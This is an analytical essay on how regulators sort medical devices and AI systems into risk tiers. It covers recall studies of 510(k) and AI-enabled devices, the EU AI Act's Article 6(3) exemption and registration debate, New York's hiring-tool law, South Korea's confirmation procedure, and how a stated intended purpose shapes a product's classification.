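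The two witnesses also disagreed about how common serious recalls are. Hall divided 89 Class I recalls of 510(k) devices over five years by 19,873 submissions and got 0.45%. Zuckerman objected that some of those submissions had failed and that some cleared devices never went on sale. The FDA cleared about 90% of the 510(k) submissions for Class I and II devices that it evaluated from 2003 to 2007, according to a GAO report summarised in *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*. Leaving out the 10% that failed would raise Hall's figure only to about 0.5%.

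Zuckerman also pointed out that many recalls come years after clearance, so recently cleared devices had not had time to fail. Hall's count included recalls of older devices too, which weakens this objection. Including Class II recalls, such as DePuy's, makes a bigger difference. Dubin and colleagues' nine-year estimate for 510(k) devices rises from 0.9% to 12.6% when it covers recalls of every class.

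### How many faults could a stricter review have caught?

Review before sale cannot prevent problems that arise later, such as manufacturing mistakes. Hall, who also advised a national 510(k) coalition as a lawyer and ran a device start-up, sorted 118 Class I recalls from 2005 to 2009 by cause. In 51, the cause was something reviewers could at least in theory have found, such as a design fault or poor instructions. In 61, the cause arose after the device reached the market. The other six involved counterfeit or sham products.

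Excluding the six counterfeits and shams, Hall attributed about 55% of the recalls to problems that arose after market entry. For 510(k) devices alone, the split was almost even, at 43 to 46. The manufacturing objection therefore rules out about half of the serious 510(k) recalls as evidence against the route.

Hall thought that more clinical trials would not have prevented even those, because 35 of the 43 came from weak quality systems, such as poor design controls and too little bench testing. This doesn't quite follow, because a trial can expose a bad design whatever caused it. Zuckerman, for example, argued that studying the accuracy of Abbott's strips before sale would have kept millions of patients from using them.

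PMA review would still have missed some faults. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen suggested that it might have identified some of the risks sooner, but *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* cautions that the trials may have been too small to detect these malfunctions. Mooghali and colleagues, whose work is reported in RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, examined 193 high-risk therapeutic devices approved through PMA. They stressed the need to monitor devices after sale, which suggests that even PMA misses a good deal.

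Maisel looked at recalls of all three classes from 2003 to 2009, using causes the FDA had assigned. Manufacturing processes accounted for 28.8% of the 510(k) recalls, device design for 28.4%, and faulty materials or components for 16.3%. Another 11.9% came from changes to a specification, procedure or supplier that had an unintended effect. Devices cleared through a "special" 510(k), a submission for firms modifying their own products, made up 34.2% of the recalled group and 22.3% of the others. That fits the worry that small changes add up, although firms may also use this submission more often for complicated products that need frequent revision.

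### Do faults pass from a predicate to its descendants?

Two studies published on the same day in January 2023 compared 510(k) devices with one another, which avoids comparing pacemakers with wheelchairs. They tested whether a predicate's recalls were associated with recalls of the device that relied on it.

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) covers 156 devices that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates the researchers could identify, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate that also had a Class I recall. Firms had used 104 of the 156 recalled devices as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

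The 44% needs a comparison, because it would show no added risk if the same share of devices without a recall had such predicates. Kadakia and colleagues therefore compared devices whose predicates had Class I recalls with matched controls. The first group was 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall, and even the low end of the 95% confidence interval (3.6 to 11.4) is a large difference.

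According to a press report that the National Center for Health Research reposted as *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk*, the FDA replied that fewer than 150 recalls over five years should be "considered in the context" of more than 120,000 devices that had used the route. This is the base-rate objection again, and it doesn't weaken the ratio, which already compares similar numbers of devices. The base rate does help in estimating the absolute risk. If the matched devices had Dubin and colleagues' average risk of 0.9% over nine years, a ratio of 6.4 would put the risk of a Class I recall at about 6% for devices with such a predicate.

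In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) used software to extract predicates from the public documents of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018, then looked for Class I and Class II recalls up to the end of 2020. Firms had recalled 4,007 of the devices, or 11.4%. Devices whose predicates had three or more recalls still open were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. That is an increase of about 81% on the average risk, though the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 15.8 percentage points.

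About 94% of devices cited no predicate with an open recall, and only 0.8%, or some 280 devices, cited predicates with three or more open recalls. Even if the predicates caused all of the extra risk in that last group, they would explain about 26 of the 4,007 recalls.

The same calculation on Kadakia and colleagues' figures gives a very different answer. If a recalled predicate really multiplied the risk by 6.4, about 47 of the 56 recalls would not have happened if the risk had stayed at its ordinary level. Part of the gap arises because Everhart's team included the much more common Class II recalls and counted only predicate recalls that were still open. Serious recalls may also cluster among related devices more than moderate ones do.

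Everhart and colleagues found smaller links between recalls and other features of a submission. Devices that cited more predicates had somewhat more recalls, and so did devices whose newest predicate was younger. Maisel had seen both patterns in earlier data but warned against blaming the number of predicates, because a submission with many of them often covers several products, any of which might fail. The age of the predicate may matter for AI, because firms tend to cite recent devices, and faults have had little time to appear in a device that has been on sale for only two years.

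None of these studies can establish that the fault was inherited. Hall found that automatic defibrillators and infusion pumps accounted for 28% of Class I recalls. The predicate for a new infusion pump is normally another infusion pump. Both can kill a patient by delivering the wrong dose, so both have a high chance of a Class I recall even if the newer pump shares no faulty part with the older one. If the same firm made both, they may also share a supplier and a factory, and the firm may be consistently prompt or late in recalling its devices. Matching can control for these factors only where researchers can measure them.

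Eric Henry, a compliance adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised further objections in Schmitt's *Expert* (2023), a trade press article. He argued that a firm may have fixed the predicate's problem before anyone cited it, or that a later change to the new device may have caused a recall unrelated to the predicate. These are fair points about individual devices, but they don't explain why the risk should be several times higher across a whole group, unless recalled predicates also tend to belong to more hazardous device types. Henry still advised firms to monitor their predicates, and any earlier devices in the chain still on the market, as part of their own safety work.

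A serious recall of a predicate device is best read as a warning sign worth checking before regulators clear a new device based on it. An engineer would have to compare the two faults in each case to determine whether relying on the predicate caused the later failure.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that firms had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices, or 4.8%. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 devices in November 2024 and found 60 with recalls, or 6.3%. A third analysis, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found 40 recalled devices, or 5.8%. The first two teams worked from the same FDA list, so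 the agreement among these rates is weaker evidence than it would be if all three samples were independent.

These rates are lower than the roughly 11% for 510(k) devices in general, but most AI-enabled devices are new. They are also mostly radiology products, and in Dubin and colleagues' data, firms had recalled 16% of radiology devices, against about 11% of all devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 6.2% in that field. AI-enabled devices could therefore turn out to be recalled no more often than the scanners and software they are used with, or their recalls may not have happened yet.

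Recalls of AI-enabled devices tend to come early. Among the 43 recalled devices, the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, about 15 months. Some devices were recalled more than once, and Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events in total, 43% of them within a year of clearance. They describe this as roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

The devices' short history explains part of that pattern, since a product cleared in 2023 cannot yet have had a recall in its fifth year. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimate that 3.4% of AI-enabled devices have a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. Maisel's equivalent figures for 510(k) devices cleared from 2003 to 2009 were 1.6% and 7.4%. Firms seem to recall AI-enabled devices sooner than they recalled ordinary devices in that earlier period, but not much more often. The studies differ too much in period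 and method for the small gap at five years to mean much.

The causes of recalls differ more clearly. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared 162 recalls of AI-enabled 510(k) devices with 43,100 recalls of other 510(k) devices. Software design was the root cause of 42% of the AI recalls and 7% of the others. Software design and device design together accounted for 50% and 22%. Firms were still investigating the cause of another 23% of the AI recalls, so the share due to design may be higher.

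This weakens Hall's objection for AI. A bad batch of catheters may leave the factory years after the FDA reviewed the design. A flaw in released software is usually present in every copy from the start, and a good enough test before clearance could find it. Updates can add flaws later, but Chen and colleagues traced only seven of the 162 recalls to software changes.

Lee and colleagues grouped the 182 recalls by what went wrong for the user, attributing 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* describes software that lost scans or sent them to multiple patients. It also lists recalls for low battery life and a faulty tilt mechanism, so an "AI device recall" can be for a hardware fault unrelated to the trained model.

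Lee and colleagues grouped devices by whether the FDA's public summary reported no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, they found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues studied. Before adjustment, firms had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, a threefold difference similar to Lee's. The difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, their model estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and a 3.7% chance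 with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily.

Hardware probably explains some of this. Devices that combined software with a physical machine made up about a quarter of the sample but two-thirds of the recalled devices, and this was the strongest association in the model. The statistical method also shrinks weak effects towards zero to avoid reading too much into 43 recalls. Ren and colleagues present missing information about clinical studies as a risk factor for recall. They estimated a 39% increase in risk, but the data are compatible with anything from a 16% reduction to more than a threefold increase.

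*PROACTIVE-AI* is a tool that predicts recalls of AI software, and its most influential input was the number of patients in clinical trials. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding but isn't independent evidence for it, because the tool's developers used the same dataset. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that untested AI devices are recalled more often, but they don't establish how much of the difference a trial would remove.

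In Lee and colleagues' analysis, company type predicted recalls more strongly than validation did. Publicly traded companies made about 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall after adjustment. The researchers suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too quickly. Some of the difference may also reflect better detection, since large companies may have more customers to notice faults and bigger departments to handle complaints. Recall counts alone cannot show whether a company has worse products or reports faults more readily.

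### Why recalls do not reveal a firm's motive

If firms deliberately chose weak predicates to get risky products into a lighter tier, we would expect the link that Kadakia and colleagues found. We would also expect it if firms simply cited the most similar product on the market and hazardous products resembled one another. The predicate's recall may also have come after the citation, as with some of the surgical meshes.

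To show that a firm had gamed the clearance process, an investigator would need to know which other predicates it could have used and what its staff knew about the one they chose. Recall databases don't contain this information. The absence of a published clinical study is also ambiguous. The developer may have avoided testing because it feared the result, skipped a test that the FDA didn't ask for, or run one that never appeared in the public summary.

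The FDA sometimes let makers of high-risk devices use the lighter 510(k) route. Thirteen of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices in Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen's study were in Class III, the high-risk class. From 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices through the 510(k) route, under the same temporary rule that covered metal-on-metal hips. The makers did not need to disguise these products as moderate-risk, because the FDA accepted the lighter submissions knowing the products were classed as high-risk.

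## What happens when developers judge their own products to be low-risk?

Even the makers of metal-on-metal hip implants had to send the FDA a submission before selling them. A firm that puts its own product in the lowest class usually has nothing to submit, so a mistake can last until an inspector or a doctor notices it. The AI Act's Article 6(3) filter works in much the same way, since the provider decides whether its system is high-risk and an authority may review that decision later.

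### Two products that began in the lowest class

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, collected a few drops of blood from a fingertip in a tube called the Capillary Tube Nanotainer. It treated the tube as a Class I device, exempt from review before sale. American device rules put a plain capillary tube for drawing blood in Class I, but they put devices that collect and handle blood specimens for later testing in Class II. FDA inspectors who visited Theranos in August and September 2015 decided that the Nanotainer belonged in Class II. They recorded that the company was shipping an uncleared device between California, Arizona and Pennsylvania, and they faulted how it had validated the design.

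Theranos had been testing the public's blood at Walgreens pharmacies since autumn 2013, about two years before the inspectors objected to the tube's class. The company then corrected the problem quickly. By mid-October 2015 it had stopped using the tube for every test except a herpes test that the FDA had cleared that July. The inspectors' observations were not a final FDA ruling, and it remains unclear why Theranos chose Class I. Juries later convicted two of its executives of fraud over claims about the capabilities of its technology and business, not over how it classified the tube.

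The second product was a chatbot from Babylon, a British company. It asked people about their symptoms, then suggested possible causes and what to do next. Babylon registered it in the UK as Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. In 2018 the company announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for British family doctors, for which the average pass mark was 72%.

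In 2017, David Watkins, a cancer specialist in the National Health Service, began using a pseudonym to post examples of what he considered unsafe advice from Babylon's chatbot. In one widely reported test, the chatbot suggested a panic attack to a woman with sudden chest pain but raised the possibility of a heart attack for a man with the same symptoms. In February 2020, Babylon called Watkins a troll and said it had found genuine errors in 20 of the roughly 2,400 tests he had run. That December, more than three years after his first warnings, the British device regulator, the MHRA, wrote to Watkins that it shared his concerns. The letter did not move the software into a higher class.

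It may not have been able to, because the UK was still using the older European classification rules, under which much diagnostic software could be Class I. The EU's newer Medical Devices Regulation would put a symptom checker in at least Class IIa. So Babylon may have classified its product correctly under a rule that set the tier too low, while the FDA's inspectors thought Theranos had misapplied a rule that was adequate. An inspection could correct a developer's misclassification in weeks, but correcting the rule itself required a change in the law.

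### The four conditions of the Article 6(3) filter

Annex III, the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, catches some systems that do little more than clerical work. The filter is meant to let those out. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
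- improve the result of something a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment of a kind that Annex III covers.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

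Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system needs to meet only one of the four conditions, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is harmless. If the system meets none of them, the provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that it does no harm. The Commission interprets the filter narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights, and asks whether the system materially influences the outcome of a decision. The filter does not apply to medical devices and other regulated products that are high-risk through Annex I.

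Providers can't rely too heavily on this reading. The European Commission itself says the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 6 means. The guidelines also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026; the draft came out on 19 May, and the public consultation ran until 23 June, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

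### A tool that sorts job applications

Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts job applications. Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter applications, so the tool is high-risk unless it qualifies for an exemption. Whether it qualifies depends on what the tool does to sort them.

| Condition | A version that would probably pass | A version that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Files each application under the vacancy it names and flags duplicates and missing pages | Labels applications "useful" or "less useful" |
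| Improving finished human work | Checks a recruiter's finished shortlist for contradictions with the recruiter's own notes | Replaces the shortlist with a substantially different one |
| Detecting decision patterns | Reports, after the recruiter has decided, that similar applications fared differently in the past, and leaves a person to look into it | Works out hiring criteria from past decisions and proposes a new decision |
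| Preparatory task | Converts CVs to one format and sorts degrees into standard categories | Scores how well each CV fits the job description |

The draft guidelines discuss the last pair directly. The other versions are adapted from examples about school admissions, visa files and benefit decisions, so a provider would have a little less to rely on for them.

Procedural and preparatory tasks overlap, but a preparatory task must come before the assessment begins, while a narrow procedural task may take place during it if it stays clearly defined and limited. Under the second condition, an "improvement" may not change the rights or the legal or economic position of the people affected. For example, a system could correct the grammar in a rejection letter but could not change the decision to reject.

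The third condition gives the software a larger role, because its findings may lead a person to reopen a decision. The European Commission therefore expects the tool to explain any discrepancy it flags, and the reviewer to re-examine the material behind the original decision. A recruiter who clicks "accept" on each alert would not be doing a proper review.

Most of the remaining systems cannot be exempted because they profile people. A tool that predicts how well applicants would do the job evaluates their personal characteristics, which is profiling, so none of the four conditions can exempt it. The same rule applies when a system profiles people other than the applicants. The draft describes a system that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions. It could meet the third condition, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Grouping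 people by a fact such as age or height is not necessarily profiling, as long as the system draws no conclusions about them from it.

Small differences in what a program does can change its classification. A program that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter qualifies as a narrow procedural task. If the program chooses the qualifications itself, the Commission considers it high-risk, because the choice affects who has a chance of getting the job. Software that displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the listed use altogether, but software that highlights the "relevant" parts probably wouldn't be exempt, because selecting them requires a judgement about relevance.

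A provider might try to sell the tool as separate modules that read CVs, group skills and rank candidates. The Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. It applies the same rule to AI agents that pass work to one another. A module can keep its own exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape or supply outputs that materially influence the decision.

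Recruiters mostly buy such tools to reduce the number of applications they have to read, and a score or a ranking does that. The versions that pass the filter tidy the applications but leave recruiters with almost as many to read. On the Commission's reading, then, the filter is of little use to providers of the products that employers most want, which gives those providers a reason to describe their products as something more modest. Having a person approve the ranking would not be enough to exempt a product.

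### Writing the decision down, and being overruled

Under Article 6(4), a provider that uses the filter must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give it to national authorities on request. Article 49(2) also requires the provider to register the system in an EU database.

The European Commission's *Article 80* page sets out what happens if an authority disagrees:

1. A market surveillance authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system is high-risk must evaluate it against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
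2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply and may set a deadline. It also tells the Commission and the other member states if people use the system outside its own country.
3. The provider must correct all the systems concerned that it has made available in the EU, including those in other countries.
4. If the provider misses the deadline, it faces a fine, and the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

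A provider that corrects its system by the deadline can still be fined under Article 80, but only if the authority can prove that it misclassified the system to get around the rules.

The procedure also works only if the provider has used the filter. A provider can instead claim that its system is not on the Annex III list at all, usually by defining the intended purpose narrowly. It then does not have to write an assessment under Article 6(4) or register the system. This is reasonable for a spelling checker, whose provider would otherwise have to document that it is not a recruitment tool. But it also means that a provider claiming to be outside Annex III leaves fewer records than one that uses the filter, even though its claim is bolder.

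The Commission may add or modify the filter's conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that doing so is needed to protect people. Much of that evidence would have to come from providers' assessments and the database.

### The dispute over registration

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the registration duty for systems that use the filter. It reasoned that these systems perform only narrow or procedural tasks, so requiring their providers to register was a disproportionate burden. Providers would still have had to document their assessments and produce them on request.

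EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital-rights and human-rights groups including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, objected that the authorities might not know which providers had exempted themselves. Officials can make little use of their power to request a document if they don't know the product exists. In January 2026, the EU's two data-protection bodies had warned that without registration, providers would be more tempted to claim the exemption without good grounds.

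The European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the entry. Their amendment deletes the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still includes the provider's name and contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, whether it is still on the market, and which of the four conditions the provider relies on.

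The public entry still gives the condition for the exemption, so EDRi slightly overstates the change when it says the reasons are gone. But a reader learns very little about a tool that sorts job applications from the phrase "preparatory task". With the summary, a researcher could have checked whether the provider's reasoning and its sales page described the same product. Now only an authority that asks for the full assessment can do so. The list of countries is also gone, so a Portuguese official, for example, can no longer tell from the database whether a system is on sale in Portugal.

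The Commission's complaint about burden has some merit. A start-up whose program only removes duplicate applications gains nothing from filing a public form, and thousands of such entries could hide the few worth reading. But the final compromise might save a provider an afternoon's work at most, because it leaves out a short summary of an assessment the provider must still write in full.

Registrations for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a part of the database that only the authorities can see. It is also too early to know how many providers will use the filter or which condition they will rely on most.

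### How well do people classify AI systems?

Some providers will misclassify their systems by mistake. In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies were using. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, but even its researchers, who study the law professionally, could not decide about the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% across the market. The final text and the draft guidelines have since settled some of those doubts, so the 40% should not be taken as a current estimate.

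In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that turned the EU AI Act's rules into a series of questions, and had 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff try it. The researchers watched the first 11 classify their own AI projects. The other 67 used the tool alone while it recorded their clicks.

Of those 67, 21 (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question that determines whether a system is high-risk as a regulated product. To answer it, they had to know whether any of some 20 EU product laws applied and whether that law required a third-party assessment. Participants also had trouble with the term "safety component", because the AI Act and the EU's machinery law defined it differently. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could confidently give the wrong answer. Others were unsure but answered anyway,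 and may have been wrong.

When Schnitzer and colleagues asked about banned practices, several participants considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was intended for. Unlike the mistakes that led to a lighter tier, this one would tend to make a system look more dangerous than it is under the law.

The study measured where people struggled and how confident they felt, so it cannot show what share of providers would choose the wrong tier. Half of the participants in the first group who answered a follow-up question felt confident using the tool by themselves, but that doesn't show they would choose correctly. People opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other help. Only six of the 67 clicked for an expert's contact details, although participants rated having an expert contact very highly. Most of these employees also had no legal training, and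 a large company would normally send a difficult case to its lawyers. The results therefore probably apply more to small firms, which may have no lawyers.

The 2026 amendments may reduce some of this confusion. They rewrote the definition of a safety component and moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach. They also state that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This gives engineers who were honestly unsure a clearer rule, but EDRi worries that other firms can use the same wording to present systems that affect workers' safety as optimisation tools.

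Even across a large group of providers, it may be hard to tell confusion from deliberate avoidance of the high-risk tier. Avoidance produces errors only towards the lighter tier, while confusion should in principle produce errors in both directions. But honest errors may lean towards the lighter tier too, because a provider that has never heard of a product law is more likely to overlook it than to apply it by mistake. A firm can also sincerely believe the answer that saves it money. A surplus of doubtful exemptions would be a good reason to read the assessments behind them, but it would not prove bad faith.

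### New York City's hiring law

New York City lets employers make the first decision about whether its law on AI hiring tools applies to them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance.

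The city's rules make it fairly easy for an employer to decide that its tool is not covered. They cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer that treats a score as one of several equally weighted factors can conclude that the law does not apply to its tool.

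Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The researchers could not tell whether the employers without audits had broken the law. Some may have used no such software, some may have decided in good faith that theirs was not covered, and others may have ignored the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit shows neither compliance nor a violation.

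New York's State Comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, reported on enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in the period audited, which is not very surprising, because applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know a company is using. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of them did not reach the right department.

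The Comptroller's findings are only potential violations, and a sample of 32 is too small to give a rate for the whole city. Still, two sets of reviewers reached very different counts from the same public evidence, which suggests that the low official number reflected how hard the department looked more than how well employers behaved. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, so employers in doubt had little reason to comply.

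The comparison with Europe is imperfect because Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible, whereas the Article 6(3) filter is for the provider that sells the tool, and the EU's maximum fines are far higher. But New York does show that companies are hard for outsiders to check when they consider themselves exempt and don't have to tell anyone. The European database would at least show which providers had claimed the filter and on which condition. A provider that claims to be outside Annex III would be as hard to find as the employers in New York.

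### Asking the authority first in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI, a category that covers fields such as health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. An operator must check in advance whether its system belongs in the category, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm its conclusion. The minister can consult a committee of experts on difficult cases.

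This is close to the 513(g) request that device firms can send to the FDA. The EU offers something looser. According to the European Commission, a provider in doubt may put questions to the AI Act service desk or a national authority, but remains responsible for classification.

A confirmation procedure mainly helps companies that want the right answer. It would have helped the employees who puzzled over "safety component", and it gives an official opinion to small firms that could not afford a lawyer's. It does much less to prevent avoidance, because a company that expects an unwelcome answer does not have to ask. The ministry also relies on the company's own description, so a company that describes a ranking tool as a filing tool may get an official letter confirming the wrong tier.

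## How far can a stated purpose or a human reviewer keep a product in a lower tier?

Device law and the AI Act both classify a product mainly by what its maker says it is for. South Korea's ministry, like most authorities that sort products into tiers, has to start from the company's own account of its product. A modest description can keep a product in a lighter tier if the firm's advertising, design and sales practice are consistent with it. Human review counts for less. In American device law, a program can escape regulation if a doctor is able to check its reasoning, but under the AI Act, having a person approve the output makes little difference.

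### Why classification starts with purpose

A product's risk depends on its use as well as its design. Software that estimates a person's age from a photograph does little harm when it sorts holiday pictures, but it can do great harm if border officials rely on it and it misclassifies a 15-year-old asylum seeker as an adult. A regulator cannot judge who might be hurt or how accurate the software needs to be without knowing how it will be used. Classifying products by capability would also put far more of them in high-risk tiers, because a language model that plans a dinner menu can also rank job applicants.

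The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this question in 2012 in a dispute over a system that records electrical activity in the brain. Its maker, BioSemi, said the system was not meant for medical use, but a competitor, Brain Products, argued that it still needed certification as a medical device. The Court held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise research laboratories would have to pay for clinical evidence they don't need because a hospital might buy the same equipment.

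Makers also can't be responsible for everything their customers do. BSA, a software trade association, argues in comments on draft AI Act guidelines that a third party that changes a system's purpose should be solely responsible for the result. And some unplanned uses are good. American doctors may use a legally sold device "off-label", for a purpose its label doesn't mention. Heart specialists have long put metal stents made for bile ducts into the narrowed blood vessels of children, for whom few approved stents existed. If every foreseeable use counted as the maker's purpose, stent firms would have had to run trials on children with rare heart defects or stop selling to the hospitals that treat them.

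The method's weakness is that the manufacturer writes the description and gains from a modest one. As its title suggests, *Crafting an intended purpose*, British guidance for makers of stand-alone medical software, treats the statement as something the manufacturer composes. It explains the benefits of a clear and accurate statement, but a firm that wants a lower tier may find vagueness more useful.

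### What evidence can contradict the maker?

American regulations define intended use as the firm's "objective intent". The FDA can infer this from the firm's statements and from how it designs and distributes the product, even without an internal memo admitting the real purpose. The AI Act's definition relies more on the provider's own words. The European Commission's draft guidelines define the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation.

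| Evidence | American device law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Label and instructions | The usual starting point; in a 510(k) review, the FDA judges intended use from the proposed label | Part of the definition of intended purpose |
| Advertising and sales talk | Can reveal a use that the label leaves out | Part of the definition |
| Design | Can help to show intent | Not in the definition, but the Commission's draft considers what a system is able to do |
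| Known use by customers | Can help to show intent, but knowing about doctors' off-label use is not enough alone | Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose |

Doctors also put the bile-duct stents into the arteries of many adults, a use the label did not cover. A stent for arteries normally needed PMA, while one for bile ducts needed only 510(k) clearance, and the FDA had to judge the intended use from the label that the firm proposed. The agency can require a warning if it expects a harmful off-label use. It made firms state that nobody had established the safety of these stents in blood vessels, but doctors kept using them there.

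Kevin Colquitt, a former stent salesman, sued Abbott, alleging that the company had obtained clearance for its stents to be used in bile ducts while intending to sell them for blood vessels. A Texas jury found for Abbott in 2016.

Known use may become stronger evidence for AI than it has been for medical devices. A stent maker doesn't see how doctors use its product in the operating theatre, but a company that runs an AI system on its own servers may be able to see that half its customers are screening job applicants. Privacy promises can prevent the company from looking, and software that runs on a customer's own computers may send no usage data back. Where usage records are available, they could help an authority decide whether a provider described its market sincerely.

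### Blood pressure on a wellness wristband

The FDA leaves a "general wellness" product largely alone if it poses a low risk and its maker intends it only for wellness. In 2016, Congress added a related exemption to the device statute for software that is meant to maintain or encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Step counters and sleep trackers fit easily, but products that measure blood pressure are harder to place, because an athlete can use the same reading to track fitness that a doctor can use to detect hypertension.

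In 2025 WHOOP added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights to one of its wristbands, giving wearers daily estimates of their systolic and diastolic pressure. The company described it as a wellness feature and said it was not for diagnosis. On 14 July 2025 the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter treating the feature as an unauthorised medical device. It argued mainly that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a disclaimer could not outweigh what the feature was designed to do. The agency also said the risk was not low, because people may act on a wrong reading.

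WHOOP said the FDA was overstepping its authority and kept the feature. Its argument was reasonable, since wristbands already reported heart rate and breathing rate, which doctors also use. But the company had taken a different route with the same wristband's electrocardiogram feature, which the FDA had cleared.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA published new wellness guidance that moved the boundary towards WHOOP's position. The agency now accepts that a non-invasive wearable may estimate blood pressure, oxygen saturation or even blood glucose as a wellness product. The maker must not offer it for diagnosis or treatment, present it as a substitute for an authorised device, or let it guide specific medical decisions. If it displays the kind of values doctors use, the maker should have validated them. The product may suggest that a user see a doctor about an unusual reading, but it may not name a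 disease or call the result abnormal.

These conditions partly answer the FDA's earlier objection. A validated estimate is less likely to mislead, and a wearer with a worrying number can still learn that a doctor's opinion might help. But the maker decides whether its validation is good enough, and the FDA does not check that before sale. The agency also cannot control what wearers do with the number. Someone who sees 165 over 100 every morning can easily look up what it means, even if the app doesn't use the word "hypertension".

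The hypothetical firm that replaced its irregular-heartbeat warning with a "rhythm balance" chart would therefore have a little more room than before to show a wellness trend. It would still have a problem if the chart worked only as a disguised heart diagnosis, because the FDA can consider the product's design as well as its wording.

### When a doctor can check the reasoning

Clinical decision support software helps health professionals choose a test, diagnosis or treatment. In 2016 Congress took some of it out of the legal definition of a device altogether. A program qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

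1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the program.

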